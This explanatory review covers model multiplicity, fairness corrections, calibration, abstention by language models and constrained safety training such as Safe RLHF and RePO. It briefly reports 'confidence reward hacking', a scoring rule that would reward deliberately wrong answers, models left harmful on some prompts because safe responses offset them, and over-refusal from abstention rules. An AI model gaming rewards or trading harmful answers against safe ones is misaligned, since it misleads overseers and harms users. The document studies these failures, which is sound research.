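The fairness rule eliminated the unique best model and left a tie for the new best. This can happen when the permitted models lie in separate regions, which makes the permitted set non-convex. Adding a fairness rule without changing the limit on errors can only shrink the set of acceptable models, so it cannot increase ambiguity across the whole set. Ambiguity can increase if the developer also accepts a few more errors for the sake of fairness, because the looser limit admits models that the original one excluded.

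Long and colleagues also tested real correction methods. In one experiment, they trained random forests to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed, and the models mostly agreed. They then applied a fairness correction to each model, which reduced the gaps between groups and slightly lowered accuracy. After the correction, about half of the students still got consistent predictions across all seeds, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

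A similar pattern appeared in data from Brazil's college entrance exam, where models predicted humanities results and the groups were based on race. The corrections cut Mean EO from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the correction methods made scores more stable across seeds for the more stable half of the students and much less stable for the other half. With another method, however, the models agreed on 90% of cases. In a separate dataset on US high school students, strict and loose versions of one correction produced about the same instability. These results suggest that how a developer enforces a target can affect stability more than how strict the target is.

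Some correction methods randomize decisions on purpose. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a target called equalized odds, which requires each group to have the same chance of a yes among people with the same true outcome. For example, two groups of loan applicants must have equal approval rates among those who would repay, and also among those who would default. Their method adjusts a trained classifier without retraining it. With two groups, there are four combinations of group and original yes-or-no decision. The method assigns each combination a probability of a final yes, choosing the probabilities that minimize expected loss while meeting the target.

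Suppose half of the applicants in each group would repay, and both kinds of error are equally costly. The classifier's approval rates are as follows:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% | 40% |
| Group B, before correction | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, after correction | 85% | 40% |

The best solution leaves group A alone and approves a random quarter of the group B applicants whom the classifier rejected. In group B, this raises the approval rate from 80% to 85% among those who would repay and from 20% to 40% among those who would default, which matches the rates in group A. But the error rate in group B rises from 20% to 27.5%, and two group B applicants with identical files can get different decisions.

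In the earlier harm budget example, constraints on a total also led to randomness, but the best policy needed a random choice on at most one prompt. Here the correction uses only a person's group and the classifier's yes or no, so it can't distinguish between rejected applicants in group B and has to apply the same random choice to all of them, who make up half of the group. A policy that uses more information about each case needs random choices for fewer people.

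Hardt and colleagues note that a weaker target, equal approval rates only among people who would repay, doesn't require randomized thresholds when the classifier produces a score. They also argue that equalized odds encourages decision makers to collect better information, because the correction reduces performance less when the classifier is more accurate. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Srebro (2017) later showed that correcting a classifier after training can be far from optimal, and concluded that fairness has to be part of training.

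### Toxic posts and prisoners in Catalonia

The experiments so far used tables of facts about people, but Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, studied text, which is closer to the requests that language models receive. They fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, 40 separate times to label texts as toxic or not. They changed only the seed, which determined the order of the training data and the starting weights of the model's final layer. They kept the 35 models that matched the performance of an existing public one. They also trained a RoBERTa model 20 times on a different set of comments and kept 16 of the resulting models.

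They ran both groups of models on four collections of text. Among the 35 models, at least two disagreed on 34.2% of texts, and pairs disagreed on 8.3% on average. For the 16 models, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. The difference between 34.2% and 23.9% is hard to interpret, because a larger group is more likely to include a model that disagrees with the others.

Gomez and colleagues overstate the randomness when they compare the 34% to court cases that a judge decides by flipping a coin. As they note, the typical split on texts where the 35 models conflicted was about 14% to 86%, while a fair coin would split them evenly. Several of the collections were also designed to be hard for classifiers. On one of them, the public model misclassified 42% of the texts, so two equally accurate models could in principle have disagreed on 84%. An average pair disagreed on only 8.4%, so the models mostly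 made the same mistakes.

They also compared the models' disagreements with those of human annotators. The models disagreed more often on texts where the annotators had disagreed, as one would expect if borderline cases cause the conflicting decisions. But they also disagreed on some texts that the annotators had judged unanimously, so differences between seeds affected some decisions that people found clear.

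Singh and Castillo (2026) came to a more reassuring conclusion in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they searched for simple scoring models that were about as accurate as the best they could find and had similar error rates across groups. They also required that worse indicators never lower a prisoner's risk score. They found 78 such models, some of which weighted the same factors very differently.

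Two models picked at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a given person 91% of the time. For nearly 70% of people, all 78 models agreed. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the threshold.

Singh and Castillo compared this with the worst case. If r of K models are wrong about a person, then r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Total disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible across people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of the study's basic scoring model on new cases, average agreement could be as low as 54%. The actual average was much higher because the models tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have helped by narrowing the range of acceptable models. This is compatible with the threshold example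 from Long and colleagues, since a requirement can either narrow the choice or create a tie.

Their conclusion differs from that of Gomez and colleagues more than their numbers do:

| Study | Models compared | Cases with any disagreement | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues, COMPAS | All linear classifiers within one point of the best | 44% | Up to 17% |
| Gomez and colleagues, first group | 35 | 34.2% | 8.3% on average |
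| Gomez and colleagues, second group | 16 | 23.9% | 6.9% on average |
| Singh and Castillo | 78 | About 30% | 9% on average |

Gomez and colleagues call arbitrary decisions "rampant", while Singh and Castillo call multiplicity limited, even though an average pair of models disagreed slightly more often in Singh and Castillo's study. Gomez and colleagues emphasized how many cases had any conflict, while Singh and Castillo compared agreement with the theoretical minimum. In both studies, most decisions were stable, but a substantial minority depended on which model the developer happened to choose. Singh and Castillo also caution that their 78 models were all linear, came from one search procedure and covered one prison system. They did not test whether some other acceptable model would reverse a given person's prediction, as Marx and colleagues did with an exhaustive search.

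### Voting, abstaining and giving the benefit of the doubt

One remedy is to combine many models into an ensemble. Long and colleagues average the models' scores and then apply the usual threshold. They prove that if two ensembles each average m independently trained models with equal weights, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

4 × exp(−ν²m/2)

This limit shrinks exponentially as m grows, but it starts high. The formula requires 877 models to guarantee with 95% probability that two ensembles' scores differ by less than 0.1. In the experiments, far fewer models were enough to make the most unstable scores about as stable as they had been before the fairness correction, with 30 needed on the Brazilian data and 17 on the US data.

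Two ensembles can give a person nearly identical scores but opposite decisions if the person's average score is very close to the threshold. For decisions, Long and colleagues therefore also need to assume that few people have scores near the threshold.

A majority vote also fails to make decisions consistent when training runs are evenly split. Suppose 40% of runs would reject an applicant. Two single models would disagree about that applicant 48% of the time. A majority vote of 101 models would reject the applicant only about 2% of the time, so two such votes would disagree about 4% of the time. But if exactly half of the runs would reject the applicant, the vote would have a 50% chance of going either way, no matter how many models took part.

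An ensemble requires the developer to train and run many models, and it can be harder to explain than a single scoring rule. Averaging fair models does not always give a fair ensemble, although the ensembles that Long and colleagues tested stayed fair.

The alternative for evenly split cases is to abstain and leave the decision to a person or some other process. Cooper and colleagues let an ensemble decide only when self-consistency is at least 0.75, meaning no more than about 15% of models disagree with the majority. On the Old Adult data, the average random forest had an error rate of 17%. The ensemble's error rate was 8% on the cases it decided, and it would have been wrong on close to 40% of the cases where it abstained.

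But the abstention rule can leave many cases undecided. With random forests on the COMPAS data, it would abstain on almost half of the people. Cooper and colleagues reduced abstentions by building each voter from many models, but this increased errors on the cases that the ensemble decided. Abstention rates can also differ between groups. On Old Adult, the simpler version abstained much more often for men.

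Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how the same tradeoff changes with the number of models. With five models that differed only in their seeds, the ensemble abstained on every case, because even a unanimous vote of five is weak evidence, since five tosses of a fair coin all match about 6% of the time. With ten models, it abstained on 29.1% of cases in a German credit dataset and 4.3% in Adult. With 20, the figures fell to 16.5% and 2.4%.

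Abstaining on every case where any acceptable model disagrees would leave many more cases without a decision. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, point out that the abstention rate would equal the ambiguity. Under that rule, the linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues studied would give no decision for 44% of the people in the main COMPAS dataset.

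Singh and Castillo propose a fixed default instead. When models disagree, each prisoner gets the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. On new cases, this rule reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43.0% under the basic scoring model to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. Accuracy improved from 64.6% to 71.2%, partly because most released prisoners don't reoffend. The rule determines who is harmed when the models disagree, and whether that is fair is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring accuracy.

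### From classifiers to models that write

These definitions are easy to apply to language models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines a Rashomon set using several measures. Two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a fixed tolerance on each measure. A developer could use refusal rate, over-refusal and win-rate as the measures, then count the borderline prompts on which models in the set make different decisions. The developer wouldn't need to know the correct decisions, because ambiguity and self-consistency depend only on whether models agree.

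The limit of 2R(h₀) + ε, however, depends on there being correct answers, so it doesn't apply to borderline prompts. The percentages don't carry over either, because they come from particular datasets, some deliberately hard, and from models far smaller than current chatbots.

Unlike these classifiers, a language model can change its decision from one sample to the next, so a tester comparing training runs has to ask each model the same question repeatedly. It can also give partial help, so someone must first sort its responses into categories, and inconsistent sorting will look like inconsistency in the model.

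Retraining is the largest practical obstacle. Gomez and colleagues needed hundreds of hours of computing on specialized chips for models that only label text, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that repeated retraining limits their approach for large models. Ganesh and colleagues describe approximations that need less computing, such as randomly switching off parts of one trained network to imitate a set of similar models. In the moderation study, all the models in each group started from the same pretrained network, so the seeds affected only the last stage of training. The study therefore doesn't show how much models would differ if a developer repeated all of the training.

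Ensembling works for numbers and votes but not directly for text, since a refusal and a set of instructions can't be sensibly averaged. A developer could have several models vote on whether to help and let one of them write the response, or average the scores of several reward models during training. Voting would make the decision more stable on most prompts, but not on those where the models split evenly. The methods apply unchanged to separate filters that label requests as safe or unsafe, because those filters are classifiers.

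Abstention is harder to transfer to chatbots. When a loan classifier abstains, a bank employee can review the file, but a chatbot usually has no one to hand the conversation to. If it refuses whenever the models disagree, the person who asked about the padlock gets the same refusal as if every model had classified the request as dangerous. This rule makes decisions more consistent but increases over-refusal. Answering unless every model refuses would be equally consistent but would produce more harmful answers. The chatbot could also ask what the lock is for, which postpones the decision and may supply the missing information, but it can't check whether the reply is true.

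## Can a model be well calibrated and still arbitrary in single cases?

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still make arbitrary decisions in single cases, because calibration compares probabilities with frequencies over groups of cases. For example, 70% rain forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days that receive them, regardless of which days those are.

Calibration error measures how far a model is from perfect calibration. A tester groups cases by the forecast they received, finds the gap between forecast and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence on 100 questions and gets 60 right, and gives 30% confidence on another 100 and gets 30 right. The gaps are ten and zero percentage points, so the calibration error is five percentage points.

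A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one day from another. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but it won't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit the statistician Philip Dawid with the requirement that forecasts match frequencies at every level of probability. They also describe a weaker check, which a language model could pass by giving every text the same probability, even if it knew nothing about the language.

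### Two calibrated filters that disagree

Suppose a developer wants a filter that estimates the chance that the sender of a request means harm, and refuses if the estimate is above 50%. The filter can use two yes-or-no features, whether the account is new and whether the wording is suspicious. The four combinations are equally common. One candidate filter uses only the account feature, and the other uses only the wording.

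| Request | Senders who mean harm | Account filter's estimate | Wording filter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old account, ordinary wording | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| New account, ordinary wording | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Old account, suspicious wording | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| New account, suspicious wording | 90% | 70% | 70% |

Both filters have a calibration error of zero. For example, the account filter estimates a 30% chance of harmful intent for every old account, and 30% of their owners do mean harm (the average of 10% and 50%). Both filters also refuse half of all requests and make the right decision 70% of the time. Yet they make opposite decisions in the two middle rows, which are half of all cases. Someone with a new account and an ordinary question gets a refusal or an answer depending on which filter the developer installed.

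A filter that used both features could give the correct probability in every row, which would remove the disagreement about probabilities. But in the middle rows that probability is 50%, exactly at the threshold, so either decision would be equally accurate.

### Why repeated training runs disagree

Calibration can also describe a set of training runs taken together, and in that case it does force the runs to disagree. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier many times, changing only the random seed, and counts how many runs label each picture a cat. The runs are jointly calibrated if, among pictures that 30% of runs label as cats, 30% are cats, and likewise for every other share and label. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* that, on average, two jointly calibrated runs disagree exactly as often as a single run errs.

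When there are only two labels, joint calibration implies that two runs picked at random disagree as often as a run is wrong on average. On cases where a share q of runs answers yes, two random runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). By joint calibration, yes is correct for a share q of these cases, and the share 1 − q of runs that answer no are wrong on them. On the remaining cases, the share q of runs that answer yes are wrong. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the disagreement rate. Since this holds for every q, it holds overall.

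Jiang and colleagues tested whether the disagreement rate equals the error rate in networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7%, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7% of pictures. When the networks also learned from separate sets of pictures, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%.

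Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, proved that joint calibration also makes some variation in test accuracy between runs inevitable, as long as the runs make errors. For two labels, a simple formula gives its approximate size. Score an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. On a case where a share q of runs answers yes, this score has a variance of q(1 − q) between runs, whichever answer is correct. That is half the error rate of 2q(1 − q) on such cases, so the average variance per case is half the overall error rate. If errors on different cases are independent, the variance of the average over n cases is

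error rate / 2n

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test cases, the variance is 0.1/20,000, or 0.000005, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.22 percentage points. Two runs disagree on about 1,000 cases. In each of these, one run is right and the other wrong, but each run is right almost equally often, so their total numbers of correct answers typically differ by only about 30.

Jordan's full theorem doesn't assume independence and adds a term for real differences in quality between runs, equal to (1 − 1/n) times the variance of their accuracy on an unlimited supply of new cases. To check the short formula, Jordan split the ten picture classes into two groups in 511 ways and trained networks on each task. The formula's predictions fit the measured variation with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit.

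In Jordan's experiments, the extra term was tiny for fully trained networks. Across 60,000 runs on the original ten-class task, accuracy on the test set averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Jordan estimates that accuracy on unlimited new pictures would vary by only 0.03 points. A lucky seed therefore helps very little, and the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test pictures beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

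The runs differed more on individual pictures than in overall quality. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of runs and another by 60.7%. If these outcomes were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Jordan found larger differences in overall quality between runs when the test pictures were of a different type from the training pictures, and in one unstable case of fine-tuning a language model.

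### What calibration forces and what it permits

A single model's calibration doesn't require its runs to disagree. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and every run gives a 30% chance of rain every day and therefore predicts a dry day. Each run is calibrated and wrong 30% of the time, but no two runs ever disagree. The proof by Jiang and colleagues doesn't apply because the runs' yes-or-no predictions are not jointly calibrated, since none of them ever predicts rain.

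When runs are jointly calibrated, disagreement can disappear only if errors do. But joint calibration doesn't determine how the disagreement is spread across cases. A disagreement rate of 10% could mean that runs split evenly on a fifth of cases and are unanimous on the rest, or that about 5% of runs dissent on every case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that disagreement is concentrated on particular cases, while models mostly agree on those they usually get right.

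Joint calibration has to be measured for each set of runs. Jiang and colleagues did not prove why it holds for their networks, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement increases. The toxicity classifiers of Gomez and colleagues are far from the equality between disagreement and error rates. They mostly made the same mistakes, which made them more consistent but not more accurate, so they disagreed much less often than they erred.

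Jiang and colleagues note that their proof also covers a single calibrated model that picks its answers at random according to its probabilities. Suppose a language model gives one of two answers a 70% chance, and answers it gives that chance are right 70% of the time. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, two attempts at the same question differ 42% of the time, and each is wrong 42% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, its answer never varies and is wrong 30% of the time. Calibrated probabilities therefore don't justify choosing an answer at random.

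### Grading each forecast, checking subgroups and reconciling models

One reply to the two-filter example is that calibration error is the wrong target. A proper scoring rule grades every forecast separately, in such a way that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. The best-known rule is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected loss is

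(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f = p. In the example, a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, each one-feature filter has 0.21, and a filter with the correct probability in every row has 0.17, where lower is better. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score shows that the constant forecast is worse than the filters. But it gives no basis for choosing between the two one-feature filters, since their scores are equal. It also barely penalizes small errors that reverse a decision. For example, a forecast of 52% when the true probability is 48% adds only 0.0016 to the expected loss.

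Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that forecasts be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The account filter fails it because its estimates average 50% among requests with suspicious wording, while 70% of those senders mean harm. If a developer checks every combination of two features, only the correct probabilities pass. But with hundreds of features, most combinations appear in the data once or never, so nobody can measure how often their senders mean harm. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that two models can both pass on a large collection of subgroups and still differ greatly on many individuals.

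Roth and colleagues use differences between two models' forecasts to improve the models. Their procedure, Reconcile, takes the cases on which the forecasts differ by more than a tolerance ε and splits them into two groups by which model's forecast is higher. It then compares each model's average forecast in each group with the actual frequency. At least one average must be substantially wrong, because two different averages can't both match the same frequency. Reconcile finds the average with the largest error and shifts that model's forecasts in that group to correct it, which always improves the model's Brier score. It repeats this until the share of cases on which the models differ by more than ε falls below α.

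This example applies the method to the filters, leaving out a rounding step. For requests from new accounts with ordinary wording, the filters' estimates are 70% and 30%, and the actual frequency is 50%. Two corrections bring both estimates to 50%, and two more do the same for old accounts with suspicious wording. The filters now agree on every request, and their Brier scores have improved from 0.21 to 0.19. They are still wrong about the clearest cases, where both give 30% instead of 10% or 70% instead of 90%. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. Here it also leaves the middle rows exactly at the refusal threshold.

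Roth and colleagues prove that the procedure ends after at most 16(B₁ + B₂)/(αε²) corrections, where B₁ and B₂ are the starting Brier scores. For these filters, with α at 5% and ε at 0.1, the limit is 13,440, but four corrections were enough. The amount of data needed doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. They conclude that if two equally accurate models differ substantially, at least one can be improved. In their view, predictive multiplicity arises because developers restrict themselves to one type of model, such as linear classifiers, whereas a reconciled model may be of a different type.

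They also consider an objection from a person they call Kasey, who is among the 1% on whom the reconciled models still disagree. Agreement about everyone else does not help Kasey. They answer that, because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. This is a good answer for parole or insurance, but a weaker one for a chatbot, where 1% of requests can be a very large number.

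Models can also agree without a reconciliation step. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that averaging two models improves their squared error only if they differ. The average squared difference between two models' predictions equals 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2E), where E₁ and E₂ are the models' errors and E is the error of their average. For the original filters this is 2(0.21 + 0.21 − 2 × 0.19) = 0.08, which matches a difference of 0.4 on half of the cases. So if training finds nearly the best model of a given size, and doubling that size would barely reduce the error, two independently trained models must already give similar predictions.

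These guarantees concern probabilities, so two models can give close estimates, such as 49% and 51%, and still lead to different decisions. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes Du and colleagues' extension of Reconcile, which is meant to make the resulting decisions agree too.

### Confidence and abstention in language models

Developers can train a language model to state its confidence along with its answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this with reinforcement learning. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability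 that it is correct.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the choice of scoring rule matters. A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but it has no upper limit. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model reports its confidence honestly. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so training would favor the wrong answer. *RL-ARC* (2026) subtracts a Brier score from a correctness reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a broader family of rewards, in which the bonus for a correct answer can vary with confidence, and finds "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets.

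A model with well-calibrated confidence makes consistent decisions only if it acts on that confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how a test scores answers and abstentions. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above t. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as t rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

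In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less when the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the ten models they tested kept answering almost every question. On a very hard exam with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, and only 26% of its decisions about whether to answer were optimal given its own confidence.

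Wang and colleagues conclude that models often detect that they may be wrong but fail to act on it. That is only part of the problem on this exam, because every model also had a calibration error of at least 47 points. When software applied the correct threshold to the stated confidences, all ten models scored higher, but still lower than they would have by always abstaining.

A model can also abstain often without following a stated confidence threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter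 one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst model. A model that followed the thresholds with fixed confidence would not do this, although Moon notes that the stated threshold might itself have changed the model's confidence.

Training helped only partly. Moon trained one model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, and it then answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, though it should answer more at a lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds almost never made this mistake. But the caution of both versions depended heavily on wording unrelated to the risk of error. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions they answered at a threshold of 75% from 1% and 5% to more than 90%.

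A model's decisions can be largely unaffected by a stated threshold without being random. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the older model GPT-4o abstained mostly according to its own confidence, and the threshold in its instructions had little independent effect. A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model. Moon did this with a recalibrated estimate of each answer's chance of being correct, which guarantees that a stricter threshold never leads to more answers. But the recalibration needs labeled examples that resemble real use. When Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the models scored worse at a 75% threshold than if they had always abstained.

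All these tests use questions with known answers. A developer could estimate the chance that a request will lead to harm and refuse above a fixed threshold, but calibrating that estimate would require knowing what users did afterwards, which developers rarely find out. Even a perfect estimate would not settle every borderline prompt, because two people who agree that 5% of those asking about padlocks are thieves may still disagree about whether helping the other 95% justifies answering.

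## What happens when harmlessness is trained as an average?

Developers rarely learn what users did with an answer, but they can pay people to judge how harmful the answer looks and train a model on those judgments. One influential method limits the average judged harm over all prompts. A model can meet this limit and still respond harmfully to some prompts, because harmless responses to others bring the average down.

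### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which earlier training had mixed. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so a judge who must pick a single winner has to weigh helpfulness against safety. Dai and colleagues instead had crowdworkers check each response for 14 kinds of harm, then rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

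The training then works as follows:

1. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, which gives more helpful responses higher scores.
2. The harm rankings and labels train a second scorer, the cost model. A positive cost means that a response is harmful, a negative cost means that it is harmless, and zero is the boundary.
3. The language model responds to a batch of prompts, and both models score the responses.
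4. Training makes responses more likely if they score well on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the price of harm from the harm budget example.
5. Software compares a running average of the costs with the limit. It raises λ if the average is too high and lowers λ if there is room to spare.

In the last step, the logarithm of λ changes by α × λ × (average cost − limit), where α sets how fast λ changes. With λ at 1 and α at 0.1, an average cost two points over the limit raises λ to 1.22, and an average cost two points under it lowers λ to 0.82.

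Dai and colleagues first set a stricter goal, under which no response to any prompt may have a positive cost. They replaced it with a limit on the mean cost because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response is safe. Training only uses the responses that the model produces, and a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. A mean is easy to estimate from a sample, and it has the same form as the average reward that training already maximizes.

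The method worked well by the measures it was designed to improve. Dai and colleagues applied it three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Before the second and third rounds, they added new prompts that had defeated the model's safety training. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. The model also became more helpful. Adjusting λ during training gave better results than any of the seven fixed values they tried.

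However, every prompt shares the same λ. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, and training penalizes harmful responses less on every prompt, including prompts where the model still responds harmfully.

### Safety compensation

When harmlessness is trained as an average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second response is harmful.

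The negative score makes the problem worse than in the harm budget example, because a harmless answer now adds to the budget instead of using none of it. Yet a cost of −10 means only that the cost model assigns a very high probability to the response being harmless, not that the response prevented any harm. In the formula that Dai and colleagues use to train the cost model, a cost of C corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−C)) that the response is harmful. That is about 0.005% for a cost of −10 and 99.3% for a cost of 5. Averaging the probabilities gives almost 50%, which would alert a developer to a problem that the average cost hides.

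Peng and colleagues also showed this in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did little to reduce the number of unsafe responses, because the model already met the limit. At the end of their runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) fixes this by counting every negative cost as zero before averaging. The costs of −10 and 5 become 0 and 5, and their average of 2.5 exceeds the limit of zero. An average of numbers that are never negative can be zero only if they are all zero, so a limit of zero on this average applies to every response.

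In practice, RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses by the sign of their cost. Safe responses train the model only for helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty of λ times their cost. Unlike in Safe RLHF, λ never falls during training. But Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable, so a very helpful response with a slightly positive cost can still score higher than a safe one. RePO therefore only approximates a limit on every response.

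They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate steps:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Responses with no positive cost | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 | 59.50% |
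| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 | 68.60% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is the clearest case of compensation. Its average cost is almost seven points below the limit, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. SACPO fails differently on Llama, because its average cost is above the limit of zero.

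The comparison is somewhat biased in RePO's favor. It represents Safe RLHF on Alpaca with the model that Dai and colleagues released after their first round of training, not their much safer third version. RePO's training also used the cost model that produced the middle columns. GPT-4o judged different and often harder prompts. It gave lower safety rates throughout and rated SACPO above Safe RLHF on Alpaca, but it also ranked RePO first on both models.

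### Which later methods bind single prompts?

Two methods from 2025 improve on Safe RLHF in other ways but still limit only the mean. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address the risk that a model's average cost looks acceptable only because of a lucky sample. They train the model on one set of prompts with a stricter limit than necessary, then test it on a separate set. From the test they calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

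average cost in the test + t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, n is the number of test responses, and t depends on how much confidence the developer wants. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

When allowed a 10% chance of failure, the method never returned an unsafe model in 30 trials on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B. If it failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be only about 4%. But a model counts as unsafe here only if its average cost is above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and a model is tested on 4,000 prompts. Half of its responses have a cost of 9.5 and the other half −10.5, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. The upper bound on the average at 90% confidence is about −0.3, which is below the limit, so the model passes even though half of its responses are harmful.

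The stricter limit in training discourages this a little, because it adds a margin that grows with the spread of the costs. The guarantee also depends on real users sending the same mix of prompts that the test used.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above a threshold. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average within any chosen distance of the threshold. Their formula resembles RePO's, but RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging, while Pandit and colleagues average first and then set a negative result to zero. For costs of −10 and 5 with a threshold of zero, RePO's penalty is 2.5λ and theirs is zero.

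They state that their method enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on every response would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation anywhere. Their cost model scores responses from 0 to 1, so harmless responses can't receive large negative costs that offset harmful ones. They can still bring down the average, however. With a threshold of 0.1, a model could give a fully harmful response to one prompt in ten if all its other responses scored zero.

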